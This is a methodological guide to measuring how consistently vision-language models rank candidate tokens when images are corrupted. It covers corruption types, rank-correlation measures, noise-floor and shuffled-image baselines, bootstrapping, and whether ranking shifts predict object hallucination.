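ImageNet-C-style corruptions are the natural choice for claims about real photographs. Applying one type at a time lets researchers tell which type caused a change.

Even ordinary corruption can change how a model responds, as well as what it can recognize in the image. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied 29 types of corruption to images at light and heavy strength and compared the resulting captions. MiniGPT-v2 scored badly partly because it tended to avoid captioning corrupted images. In a test of token probabilities, such refusals would shift probability to tokens outside the candidate set. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model that always writes poor captions can get a high consistency score, so accuracy on the clean images needs reporting too.

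Diffusion noise adds random values to the picture according to a schedule:

$$v_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; v + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ reaches 0.04, the image has a weight of 0.2 and the noise a weight of 0.98. The schedule allows very fine steps, but late ones leave almost nothing to recognise. Late steps are useful for finding words to which the model gives high probability without visual evidence, but much less useful for testing whether it still ranks words well when the image is poor.

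A blank image removes all the content, so it provides a baseline for the language prior rather than a test of robustness. With a black image, Qwen3-VL-4B still correctly answered 36.6% of Salazar and colleagues' questions about two objects in MSCOCO photographs, although each had four possible answers. If the ranking for a heavily damaged photograph matches the ranking for a blank one, the model has probably stopped using the photograph.

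The choice of blank image can affect the results. In the experiment that kept the question's representations from the original run, accuracy in naming photographed objects was 81.9% with a noise image and 91.7% with a black one. Noise seems to do more than remove information, so it is sensible to try both.

### Why Mixup confounds the test

Neo and Chen use Mixup, which blends the image with a second one, as one of their main modifications, partly because it caused more errors than diffusion noise. Mixup has a serious flaw for testing rankings because the second image adds its own objects.

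Suppose a photograph of a lake is blended at 70% with a street scene at 30%, and the probability of "person" goes up. The model may have defaulted to a common word, which would suggest a language prior. It may also have detected the people in the street, whose outlines are still faintly visible, in which case "person" correctly describes the image it received. The rise of "person" and "bicycle" in Neo and Chen's example is ambiguous in the same way, because we can't tell from the example whether the second image contained people or bicycles.

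The weights can make this problem worse. In their formula, the weight of the original image comes from a Beta distribution with equal parameters, which is symmetric around 0.5, so half of the draws would give the second image more weight than the original. RankMixup excludes this case.

An experimenter using Mixup can fix the weight well above 0.5 and choose second images that contain none of the candidates. MSCOCO's labels help with this choice but cover only 80 kinds of object. A more direct check is to blend the same photograph with several images that contain people, several that do not, and a plain grey one, all at the same weight. If "person" rises only in the first group, the second image is responsible. If it rises just as much with plain grey, the cause is more likely the loss of visible detail.

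### Resizing

Most models resize the picture before encoding it, which can undo the damage. A blur that spreads each point over 10 pixels is obvious in a photograph 3,360 pixels wide, but it covers a single pixel and nearly disappears if the model shrinks the photograph to 336 pixels. The same blur could make a small photograph unreadable. Resizing all clean images to the model's input size before damaging them makes each severity level more consistent across images.

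Some models keep an image's original resolution and use more visual tokens for larger images. In these models, doubling the width and height gives about four times as many tokens, so a damaged image with different dimensions changes the input length as well as the image quality. The original and damaged images should have the same dimensions and go through the same processing.

Resampling also damages images. At its highest severity, the corruption that Saxena and colleagues call "upsample" removed 65.6% of the accuracy that the models gained on MMBench from having an image. They suggest, but did not directly test, that resampling and distortion disturb the small patches into which the vision encoder divides the image. Whatever the cause, the loss is large enough to justify controlling for resizing.

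### When damage raises accuracy

Damaging an image does not always lower a model's score. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the images in several benchmarks. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 23.3 with clean images and 24.1 to 24.8 with damaged ones, depending on the kind of damage. The average gain was 1.08 points.

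Xing and colleagues suggest that damage may help a model focus on the important parts of the picture, citing their finding that LLaVA-1.5's attention to science images generally became more concentrated as severity increased. However, attention can be concentrated on the wrong parts, and the gain is small. For a score near 23% on 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. The five gains are not independent confirmations, because they come from the same questions.

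The effect also depends on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 61.6 on MathVista, did not exceed its clean score on any of the benchmarks when images had these five kinds of damage. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, all three models got worse with every kind of damage, and defocus blur reduced Qwen's score from 77.89 to 54.18. Saxena and colleagues saw a few gains in newer models, all below half a percentage point, and caution that they may be noise.

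Such gains are another reason to run a small pilot and check that accuracy falls with severity before counting violations.

In the same experiments, Xing and colleagues also ran the damaged pictures through restoration software, and some of the resulting scores look like the product of a processing fault. After one set of restoration methods, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored exactly 0.00 on the image questions of ScienceQA for all five kinds of damage, and LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0 on another benchmark, MMMU, for all five. Random guessing would score above zero on multiple-choice questions, and five different kinds of damage are unlikely to produce the same score. A problem with the restored files or with reading the answers seems more plausible than a failure of vision. The scores without restoration, on which the paradox rests, vary more normally.

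### Which corruptions matter most

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, is a useful guide to choosing corruptions. It covers 49 types and includes nine models that answer directly. The table gives the average accuracy loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the model families.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
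| Upsampling | 2.31 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 30.56 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.78 | 25.32 | 0.78 | 26.30 |
| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 10.94 | 1.60 | 13.36 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 5.12 | 3.28 | 12.39 |
| Pixelation | 0.16 | 6.06 | 0.55 | 12.97 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Upsampling and elastic distortion, which warps the picture locally, do by far the most harm at high severity. JPEG compression does almost none, so a ranking that stays the same under it is weak evidence of robustness. It can still serve as a control, because if the ranking often changes under JPEG compression, the candidates are probably close to tied or the measurement is noisy. Zoom blur, shot noise and pixelation are good choices for the main test because they lower accuracy noticeably but leave most answers intact.

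The models have different weaknesses. Shot noise at high severity lowered scores by 5.12 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 12.90 for Gemma 3, so a comparison based on noise alone would favour Qwen. All the models have open weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may have other weaknesses.

Some of the changes in the benchmark alter what the picture shows more than they degrade it. Flipping images upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1, and mirroring them from left to right by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues graded responses to the altered images against the original answers. However, mirroring a photograph can move a dog from the left of a cat to the right, and inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about colour. Some of these losses may therefore come from models that described the altered picture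 correctly. When Salazar and colleagues mirrored photographs, they swapped "left" and "right" in the correct answers. For a ranking test, it is simpler to leave out flips and colour inversion, or to use them only with questions whose answers they cannot change.

### A checklist of set-up faults

Two checks that take little compute reveal many of these faults. Running the model twice on the clean image should give the same ranking, apart from near-ties that tiny numerical differences can reverse. Running it on a blank image shows what it would answer without the picture.

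| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The model prefers words outside the candidates | The candidates' total probability is low, or drops sharply with damage |
| Two names share a first token | Their probabilities are identical for every image |
| Synonyms are counted separately | One word rises while a close synonym falls by more |
| The model favours certain answer letters | One letter wins for blank images whatever the question, and rotating the options changes the ranking |
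| The preceding text differs between images | Differences in probability jump where the two captions diverge |
| The supplied text gives away the answer | The word is almost as probable with a blank image |
| The software reuses results from the clean image | Accuracy hardly falls even with a blank image |
| There are too few draws | Two runs of the clean image disagree, and many options have a frequency of zero |
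| The interface returns only the top tokens | Candidates go missing mostly at high severity |
| The second image in Mixup shows a candidate | The word rises only with second images that contain the object |
| Resizing removes the damage | Large photographs show almost no effect, while small ones do |
| The alteration changes the correct answer | Errors cluster in questions about direction or colour |
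| The software mishandles the damaged files | Different kinds of damage give identical scores, or accuracy is far below guessing |

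## Computing rank consistency

Several measures can turn the candidates' probabilities for the clean and damaged images into a score. They respond to different changes, so a ranking can look stable by one measure and unstable by another. The invented probabilities below illustrate this for a photograph of a dog, where "dog" is the only correct answer.

| Image | dog | wolf | fox | cat | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
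| Clean | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | dog, wolf, fox, cat |
| Severity 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 | dog, wolf, fox, cat |
| Severity 2 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.10 | dog, wolf, fox, cat |
| Severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | wolf, dog, fox, cat |
| Severity 4 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.18 | dog, wolf, cat, fox |
| Severity 5 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 | wolf, dog, cat, fox |

### Top-1 agreement

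The simplest measure is the share of damaged images for which the top candidate is the same as for the clean image. For $N$ damaged images,

$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\arg\max_a p_s^{(i)}(a) = \arg\max_a p_0^{(i)}(a)\bigr]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the two top candidates match and 0 otherwise, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The score is 3/5 in the example because "wolf" ranks above "dog" at severities 3 and 5.

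Hendrycks and Dietterich used the complement of this measure, which they call flip probability, on sequences of slightly altered photographs. They compared noisy images with the clean one, but in most other sequences they compared each image with the previous one. This choice affects the result. In the example, the answer differs from the clean answer at two of the five severities, but from the answer at the preceding severity at three.

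Top-1 agreement uses the model's answer on the clean image as the reference, whether or not that answer is right, so a changed answer may be a correction. On MMBench, Saxena and colleagues found that low-severity corruption turned 1.79% of answers from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only about 0.7 points, although almost 3% of answers switched between right and wrong.

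The measure also doesn't detect when the top option's lead shrinks but the ranking stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tracks this lead as the margin, the log-probability of the top option minus that of the runner-up. In the example, the margin falls from 1.10 for the clean image to 0.58 at severity 1 and 0.26 at severity 2. Every ranking measure still gives a perfect score at both levels, so the margin is a useful early warning.

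### Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation

Kendall's tau compares every pair of candidates. If $C$ pairs keep their clean order, $D$ pairs reverse, and there are $k$ candidates with no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{k(k-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. At severity 3, five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. At severity 5, two pairs reverse and tau falls to 0.33.

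Spearman's correlation uses the number of places $d_a$ that each candidate moves:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_a d_a^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, has the same range as tau. At severity 3, "dog" and "wolf" each move one place, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Because the formula squares each change in rank, it penalises one long move more than several short ones. Tau would be 0 if "cat" moved from last place to first and the others kept their relative order, and also if "dog" and "fox" traded places instead, but $\rho$ would be −0.2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

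Neither Kendall's tau nor Spearman's correlation gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. Severities 3 and 4 have the same tau (0.67) and the same Spearman's correlation (0.80), although only severity 3 changes the answer. At severity 4, "fox" and "cat" swap places, but greedy decoding would choose neither.

A weighted version of tau can separate these cases. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) favours hyperbolic weights, which decline with rank but not so fast that the lower ranks stop mattering. Suppose each pair's weight is the sum of its two tokens' reciprocal ranks on the clean image. The pair "dog" and "wolf" then has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and the pair "fox" and "cat" has a weight of 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58. With these weights, tau is 0.52 at severity 3 and 0.81 at severity 4.

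Weighting matters far more when the ranking covers the full vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs, and only about 1 million of them, or 0.02%, include any of the ten most probable tokens. Corruption could completely reorder the model's likely outputs and barely change ordinary tau. It could also reorder thousands of nearly impossible tokens and make a usable ranking look unstable. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) gives this reason for replacing tau in a different field, and adds that tau needs both rankings to contain the same items. For token probabilities, the easiest solution is to calculate tau only over a small candidate set.

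### Top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the clean image's top $k$ tokens that remain in the top $k$ for the damaged image. With $S_k$ and $L_k$ for the two sets,

$$A_k = \frac{|S_k \cap L_k|}{k}$$

Some studies instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined (*Don't Measure Once*, 2026). At severity 4, "cat" replaces "fox" in the top three, so top-3 overlap is 2/3 but the Jaccard index is 2/4.

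Both scores ignore order within the set, so top-2 overlap is 1 at every severity in the example, although the answer changes twice. The scores range from 0 to 1 only when the lists can be completely different. Any two sets of three from the same four words share at least two, so top-3 overlap cannot fall below 0.67 here.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) combines the overlaps at all depths and gives more weight to the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that are incomplete or share only some items, such as the results of two search engines. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the definition as

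$$\mathrm{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

Here $A_d$ is the overlap at depth $d$, and $p$, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. A small $p$ concentrates the weight on the first few ranks. RBO is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists.

The sum is infinite, but both lists in the example contain the same four words, so the overlap stays at 1 from depth 4 onwards and the remaining terms are easy to add. With $p = 0.5$, the first rank has half the total weight. RBO is 0.50 at severity 3, where the top word changes, and 0.96 at severity 4, where it does not.

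RBO overstates agreement between short lists. With $p = 0.9$, a complete reversal of the four words still scores 0.78, because about two thirds of the weight falls below the fourth rank, where the two lists cannot disagree. If the software instead stops the sum at depth 4, identical rankings score only 0.34. RBO is therefore a poor choice for four answer options but works well for the top 20 or 50 tokens of a full vocabulary.

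Rank-biased overlap is useful when an interface returns only the most probable tokens. Webber and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds that account for the unseen part of the lists. With five visible tokens and $p = 0.9$, ranks below the fifth have 59% of the weight, so the bounds can be far apart. With $p = 0.5$, those ranks have only 3%.

| Measure | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
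|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top answer | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weighted tau | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

For most multiple-choice experiments, tau and top-1 agreement together are enough. Tau detects changes among the lower options, and top-1 agreement shows whether the answer changed.

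### Ordered severity pairs

The across-severity order needs a different measure because it follows one image-supported token over several versions of the image. With $L$ levels, including the clean image, the share of correctly ordered pairs is

$$Q(a) = \frac{2}{L(L-1)}\sum_{s<t}\mathbf{1}\bigl[p_s(a) \ge p_t(a)\bigr]$$

$Q$ ranges from 0, if the token's probability rises at every step in severity, to 1, if the probability never rises. In the example, the probability of "dog" at severities 0 to 5 is 0.60, 0.50, 0.44, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.22. The six levels form 15 pairs, and the probability rises with severity in only one of them, from severity 3 to severity 4. The other 14 pairs have the expected order, so $Q$ is 14/15, or about 0.93.

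Other ways of choosing pairs give different scores for the same data. "Dog" has a lower probability at all five severities than on the clean image, so comparing each severity only with the clean image gives 5/5, while comparing neighbouring levels gives 4/5.

$Q$ does not depend on the size of a violation, so a rise of 0.04 counts as much as a rise of 0.80. It also does not depend on the other candidates, so "dog" losing first place twice in the example has no effect on $Q$.

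A low $Q$ may also come from a badly ordered severity scale. Saxena and colleagues found that accuracy violated the expected order in 30.2% of model-corruption combinations on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The average Spearman's correlation between severity and accuracy loss was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. Three values in random order would violate the expected order five times out of six, so severity carries some information about difficulty, though less on MMMU-Pro.

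### Near-ties and a minimum gap

A reversal means little if the two candidates were nearly tied on the clean image. "Fox" leads "cat" there by only 0.04, so a tiny change in the picture could swap them. An experimenter can exclude pairs whose gap on the clean image is below a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.05, five pairs remain, and tau is 1 at severity 4 and 0.60 at severity 3, which distinguishes the harmless swap from the one that changes the answer.

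The rule for leaving out close pairs should use only the probabilities from the clean image. "Dog" leads "cat" by 0.52 on the clean image but by only 0.04 at severity 5. Leaving out this pair because the gap has narrowed would hide a large effect of the corruption.

It is often better to set the minimum gap in log-probability than in probability. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.010 and 0.002 do not meet a minimum gap of 0.05, even though one is five times as probable as the other. The difference in log-probability also stays the same if the experimenter rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to one.

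Exact ties are common when the probabilities are estimated by repeated sampling, because several options may have a count of zero. Rounding can also cause ties, since many models calculate in bfloat16, which represents logits between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125.

If sorting software orders tied tokens by their position in the vocabulary, the tokens appear in the same order for both images, and the rankings look more alike than they are. Corsi and Urbano found this inflation in search rankings when software broke ties by document number.

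Corsi and Urbano also explain the two standard corrections for ties in Kendall's tau. Tau-a is the average result of breaking the ties at random, and tau-b adjusts for the information that the ties remove. If "fox" and "cat" count as tied on both the clean image and at severity 4, tau-a is 0.83 and tau-b is 1. They recommend the a-version when one ranking is the reference, as the clean ranking is here. However, with that version, an image with a tie in its clean ranking can never score 1, even if corruption doesn't change the ranking.

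### The noise floor

Token rankings for the clean and corrupted images would differ somewhat even if the corruption removed nothing the model needs. To measure this noise floor, the experimenter compares the rankings for the clean image with those for a harmlessly changed copy, such as one resaved as a high-quality JPEG or shifted by a few pixels.

The noise floor can be high. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted photographs sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels that left one edge around to the other. This changed between 4% and 8% of answers in five open models, 8% in GPT-4o and 7% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The experiments on the open models used no random sampling, so the shift caused the changes. These models are older, but Wani and colleagues found a similar figure of 6.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL-2B on another set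 of questions. If mild blur leaves 93% of a model's answers unchanged, it may affect the model no more than a slight shift of the image would.

The minimum gap will not remove all of this noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues show one photograph of butterflies for which the probability of the answer swings widely, rather than hovering around 0.5, as the picture shifts by a few pixels. Swings this large would pass any sensible minimum gap. The experimenter can still use the harmless copies to choose the gap, for instance by measuring how much the log-probability difference between two candidates usually changes under re-encoding.

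The effects of routine image processing can also be mistaken for those of the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise has also been slightly compressed. Saving the clean images the same way removes this difference.

### A baseline from shuffled images

Interpreting a score also requires a lower reference point, the average score for random orders. Two random orders of four words have an average tau of 0, a top-1 agreement of 0.25 and a top-3 overlap of 0.75. Their average RBO with $p = 0.5$ is 0.47, so the score of 0.46 at severity 5 is no better than chance.

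A model's rankings are rarely random. For example, it may usually rank "dog" above "fox" because "dog" is a more common word. To include this preference in the baseline, the experimenter keeps the question and candidates but replaces the image with one from another question, preferably a question with a different correct answer. The agreement between the original and new rankings shows how consistent the rankings can be without the right image.

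Wani and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's internal vectors. They divided the change caused by altering an image by the typical distance between unrelated images, which is easier to interpret than a raw distance such as 0.18. Shifting the image sideways changed the vectors by 4.1% of that typical distance, and overlaying text with an instruction to give a particular answer changed them by 77.7%.

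With both reference points, the experimenter can put any rank measure on a common scale:

$$\text{relative consistency} = \frac{m_{\text{damaged}} - m_{\text{shuffled}}}{m_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

The average tau in the dog example is 0.73. If the average were 0.95 for harmless copies and 0.40 for shuffled photographs, relative consistency would be (0.73 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60, meaning that the corruption removed 40% of the agreement that depends on having the right picture.

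### Resampling images instead of tokens

Four candidates and five severities give 30 pair comparisons per photograph, but these comparisons are far from independent. If "wolf" moves up in the ranking, several pairs can change order at once, and an ambiguous photograph will probably have pairs that change order at every severity.

In the data from Wani and colleagues, changes in the model's answer were concentrated in a minority of photographs. They made about 24 altered versions of each photograph, and 7.9% of the versions changed the answer. If these changes had been independent, about 86% of photographs would have had at least one, but only 37.6% did.

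Bootstrapping over images takes this into account:

1. Draw as many images as there are in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each image drawn, include all its severities, corruptions, questions and candidate pairs.
3. Calculate the average score.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

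Resampling single tokens or pairs would make the confidence interval much too narrow. BENCH-C, by Sui and colleagues, has 95 corrupted versions of each question. Treating all 80,655 results as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.003 for a top-1 agreement of 0.75. If results for the same question had a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed value), the interval would be about ±0.013.

To compare two models, the experimenter should use the same resampled images for both and calculate the difference in their rank consistency for each resample. Photographs that are difficult for both models then have less effect on the result.

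### The model that ignores the image

A model that ignores the image scores 1 for top-1 agreement, tau, Spearman's correlation, top-$k$ overlap and RBO, because its probabilities never change. $Q$ is also 1, because the formula counts equal probabilities as correctly ordered. Requiring a strict fall would make $Q$ 0, but tiny numerical differences could then change it to almost any value.

Weaker versions of this problem occur in practice. In the results of Sui and colleagues, Emu3-Chat had the lowest clean accuracy of 13 models, at 35.2%, but the third-highest top-1 agreement, at 0.796. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy, at 66.7%, and an agreement of only 0.753. Ranking the models by consistency alone would therefore favour one that was usually wrong, although these results do not prove that Emu3-Chat ignored the pictures.

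The most direct control is a pair of images for which the same question has different correct answers. NaturalBench, one of the question sets that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, consists of such pairs. *VisualFLIP* (2026) makes them by editing a small detail of an image, such as a colour, a printed value or the number of objects. A model that gives the same answer for both images has failed to use the changed evidence.

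In the dog example, the experimenter could add a photograph of a cat and ask the same question with the same four words. The score is the share of such pairs in which the model ranks the correct word first for both photographs. A model that ignores the image scores 0, because it ranks the words the same way for both photographs and so can be right about only one.

Applying the same corruption to both photographs shows whether a stable ranking still depends on the picture. Suppose the pair score falls from 0.90 on clean images to 0.10 at severity 3, while the ranking for the dog photographs hardly changes. The model is then probably ranking "dog" first by default. For heavy corruption, the two photographs should differ clearly, since blur could erase a small edit and make them identical.

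Shuffling the photographs reveals the same problem. If swapping in the wrong photograph leaves the ranking as consistent as damaging the right one does, the relative consistency above is 0 or undefined, even if tau is high.

### What to report

Small differences in definition can change a published figure. Saxena and colleagues give two rates at which strong upsampling turned Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers into wrong ones, 36.3% and 32.4%, and describe both in the same words. The lower rate is about nine tenths of the higher, which is close to the model's clean accuracy of 90.2%. The higher rate is therefore probably a share of the questions the model first answered correctly, and the lower rate a share of all questions.

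A report of rank consistency should state:

- which ordering it tests, and whether the reference is the clean image or the preceding severity
- the candidate tokens, how the experimenter chose them, and how much of the model's total probability they have
- the exact formula, including $k$ or $p$, the treatment of ties and any minimum gap
- the denominator, such as all questions or only those answered correctly on the clean image
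- clean accuracy and top-1 agreement next to any rank correlation
- separate results for each corruption and severity, since an average tau of 0.73 could come from mild disorder everywhere or from a few complete reversals
- the scores for harmless copies and shuffled photographs, and the result of the control with different correct answers
- the number of images and a confidence interval from resampling them

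## Testing whether ordering failures predict hallucination

If corrupting an image moves an absent object above a real one in the ranking, the model may mention the absent object. Rank changes might then predict hallucination, perhaps even in descriptions of uncorrupted images. No published study seems to have tested this directly. The closest experiments remove the image, add heavy noise to it, or try to detect hallucinations from token probabilities.

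### How the language prior could take over

Under this hypothesis, corruption removes detail from the image, which weakens the visual evidence for a real object. The language prior stays just as strong because the preceding text has not changed. Once the prior favors an absent object by more than the remaining visual evidence favors the real one, the absent object ranks above the real one.

A simplified model makes these steps precise. Suppose the logit of each token $k$ is the sum of a part from the picture, $v_k$, and a part from the text, $\ell_k$:

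$$z_k = w\,v_k + \ell_k$$

The weight $w$ is 1 for the clean image and falls to 0 for a blank one. If the picture favours token $a$ and the text favours token $b$, then $a$ loses its lead when $w$ drops below

$$w^* = \frac{\ell_b - \ell_a}{v_a - v_b}$$

Real networks do not combine picture and text this neatly, but the model shows why corrupting an image could reveal something that the probabilities for the clean image do not. The invented numbers below are for a photograph of a meal with a bowl, carrots and a table, but no fork. Each row gives the logit of a word the model wrote minus the logit of its closest rival.

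| Written word | Rival | Lead from picture | Lead from text | Clean, $w=1$ | Damaged, $w=0.5$ | Blank, $w=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bowl" (real) | "fork" | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| "table" (real) | "bench" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| "fork" (hallucinated) | "carrot" | −1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

All three words have the same lead on the clean image, so that lead cannot identify the hallucination. When the image is corrupted, "bowl" loses its lead and the lead for "fork" grows. The lead for "table" hardly changes because the text makes that word likely anyway.

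In this example, only "bowl" loses its place, and it is a correct word. A detector that treated every change in the within-image order as a warning would flag "bowl" and miss "fork". If the hypothesis is right, a better warning sign is a word the model wrote that keeps or gains probability as the image gets worse. Neo and Chen interpret the rise of "person" and "bicycle" in their illustration this way.

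Other hallucinations could show the opposite pattern. If a model wrote "wolf" when that word was barely more probable than "dog", mild image corruption might swap their ranks, and an unstable ranking would then suggest hallucination. An experimenter should therefore decide which direction to test before looking at the labels.

It is also more useful to test whether changes in a word's rank under damage predict errors in the model's description of the clean photograph than in its description of the damaged one. If the model is describing the damaged photograph and "fork" has become the most probable next word, greedy decoding writes "fork". The reversal and the hallucination are then the same event, so one cannot usefully predict the other.

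### A test on object mentions

The test needs a label and a score for each object the model mentions:

1. Have the model describe clean photographs with greedy decoding. Label the first mention of each object as real or hallucinated, and check a sample of the labels by eye.
2. Supply the same description with each damaged version of the photograph, and record the probabilities at the position of each mention.
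3. Calculate an ordering signal, such as the change in the word's log-probability lead over its strongest rival.
4. Train one simple classifier to predict the label from the clean log-probability, and another to predict it from the clean log-probability and the ordering signal. Compare the two on new photographs.

The usual measure for the comparison is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated mention gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. With $H$ and $R$ for the sets of hallucinated and real mentions, and $s_i$ for the score of mention $i$,

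$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|H|\,|R|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{j\in R}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Bigr)$$

A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score contains information but tends to rank examples in the wrong order.

Suppose a description mentions six objects, with these invented probabilities:

| Mention | Label | Clean | Damaged | Damaged ÷ clean |
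|---|---|---|---|---|
| bowl | real | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| broccoli | real | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| carrot | real | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| table | real | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| fork | hallucinated | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| spoon | hallucinated | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Pairing each of the two hallucinated mentions with each of the four real ones gives eight pairs. Low clean probability, used as a warning sign, ranks the hallucinated word as more suspicious in five of them, for an AUROC of 0.625. A high ratio of damaged to clean probability does so in six, for an AUROC of 0.75. The ratio fails only in the two pairs that include "table", the real object that the text makes likely.

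Even in a large sample, the ratio's higher AUROC would not show that the ratio adds predictive information beyond the clean probability. The ratio contains the clean probability, so it could predict the label through that alone. Step 4 therefore tests whether adding the signal improves a classifier that already uses the clean probability.

Chen, Yang and colleagues provide a baseline for that classifier in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They had six models describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and scored each object mentioned by its negative log-probability, so less probable words were rated more likely to be hallucinated. The clean probability was a moderate predictor of hallucination, with an average AUROC of 0.703 and a range from 0.643 for InternVL2-8B to 0.811 for InstructBLIP-7B.

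A small test may miss a modest improvement over an AUROC of 0.72. In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) found 275 hallucinated words in 500 descriptions. At the 22.8% hallucination rate that Chen and colleagues observed for LLaVA-1.5-13B, those descriptions would also contain about 930 correct mentions. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.72 would then be about ±0.04, even if all the mentions were independent. Comparing two classifiers on the same mentions is more precise, but using several thousand photographs would be safer.

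### What happens when the image is removed

Cho and Kim made the closest available comparison of present and absent objects. At every position in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions, they rescaled the probabilities of 176 single-token object names to add up to 100%. They recorded the highest share for any object in the photograph and for any absent object. They then removed all the visual tokens and repeated the measurement on the same descriptions.

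| Positions | Real / absent, with image | Real / absent, without image | Shift towards real objects due to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88,706 | 24.49 / 20.24 | 21.83 / 22.66 | 5.08 points |
| The 35,116 in descriptions with a hallucination | 24.42 / 21.74 | 21.73 / 23.88 | 4.83 points |
| The 190 hallucinated mentions | 32.00 / 36.44 | 30.26 / 35.23 | 0.53 points |

On average, objects in the image rank above absent ones when the model is given the image, and the order reverses without it. This fits the hypothesis that the model relies on its language prior when it lacks visual evidence.

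The typical position, however, differs from the average. At the median position, an absent object led by 3.29 points even with the image, and by 4.83 points without it. This is probably partly because most of the 176 objects are absent from any given photograph, which gives the absent group more chances to produce a high maximum. Most positions also call for an ordinary word such as "the" or "is", where the ranking of object names has little meaning. Comparing results with and without the image is more reliable than the ranking itself because it uses the same two groups of names at the same positions.

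At the hallucinated mentions, absent objects ranked first with or without the image. Cho and Kim attribute this to the language prior, but with the image present almost no other result was possible, because greedy decoding had chosen an absent object at each of these positions. The more informative finding is that the image made no detectable difference at these positions (median shift −0.18 points, p = 0.95). Even this partly reflects how the positions were chosen, because wherever the image strongly favoured an object that was present, the model would probably have named that object instead.

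At 63.2% of the hallucinated mentions, at least one of the real objects was among the 50 most probable tokens, and at 95.8% at least one was among the top 500. Cho and Kim conclude that the model retained strong visual evidence but did not select it. The top 500 tokens are only 0.33% of this model's vocabulary, but a word ranked 400th would hardly ever appear in the output, so the figure for the top 50 is more relevant.

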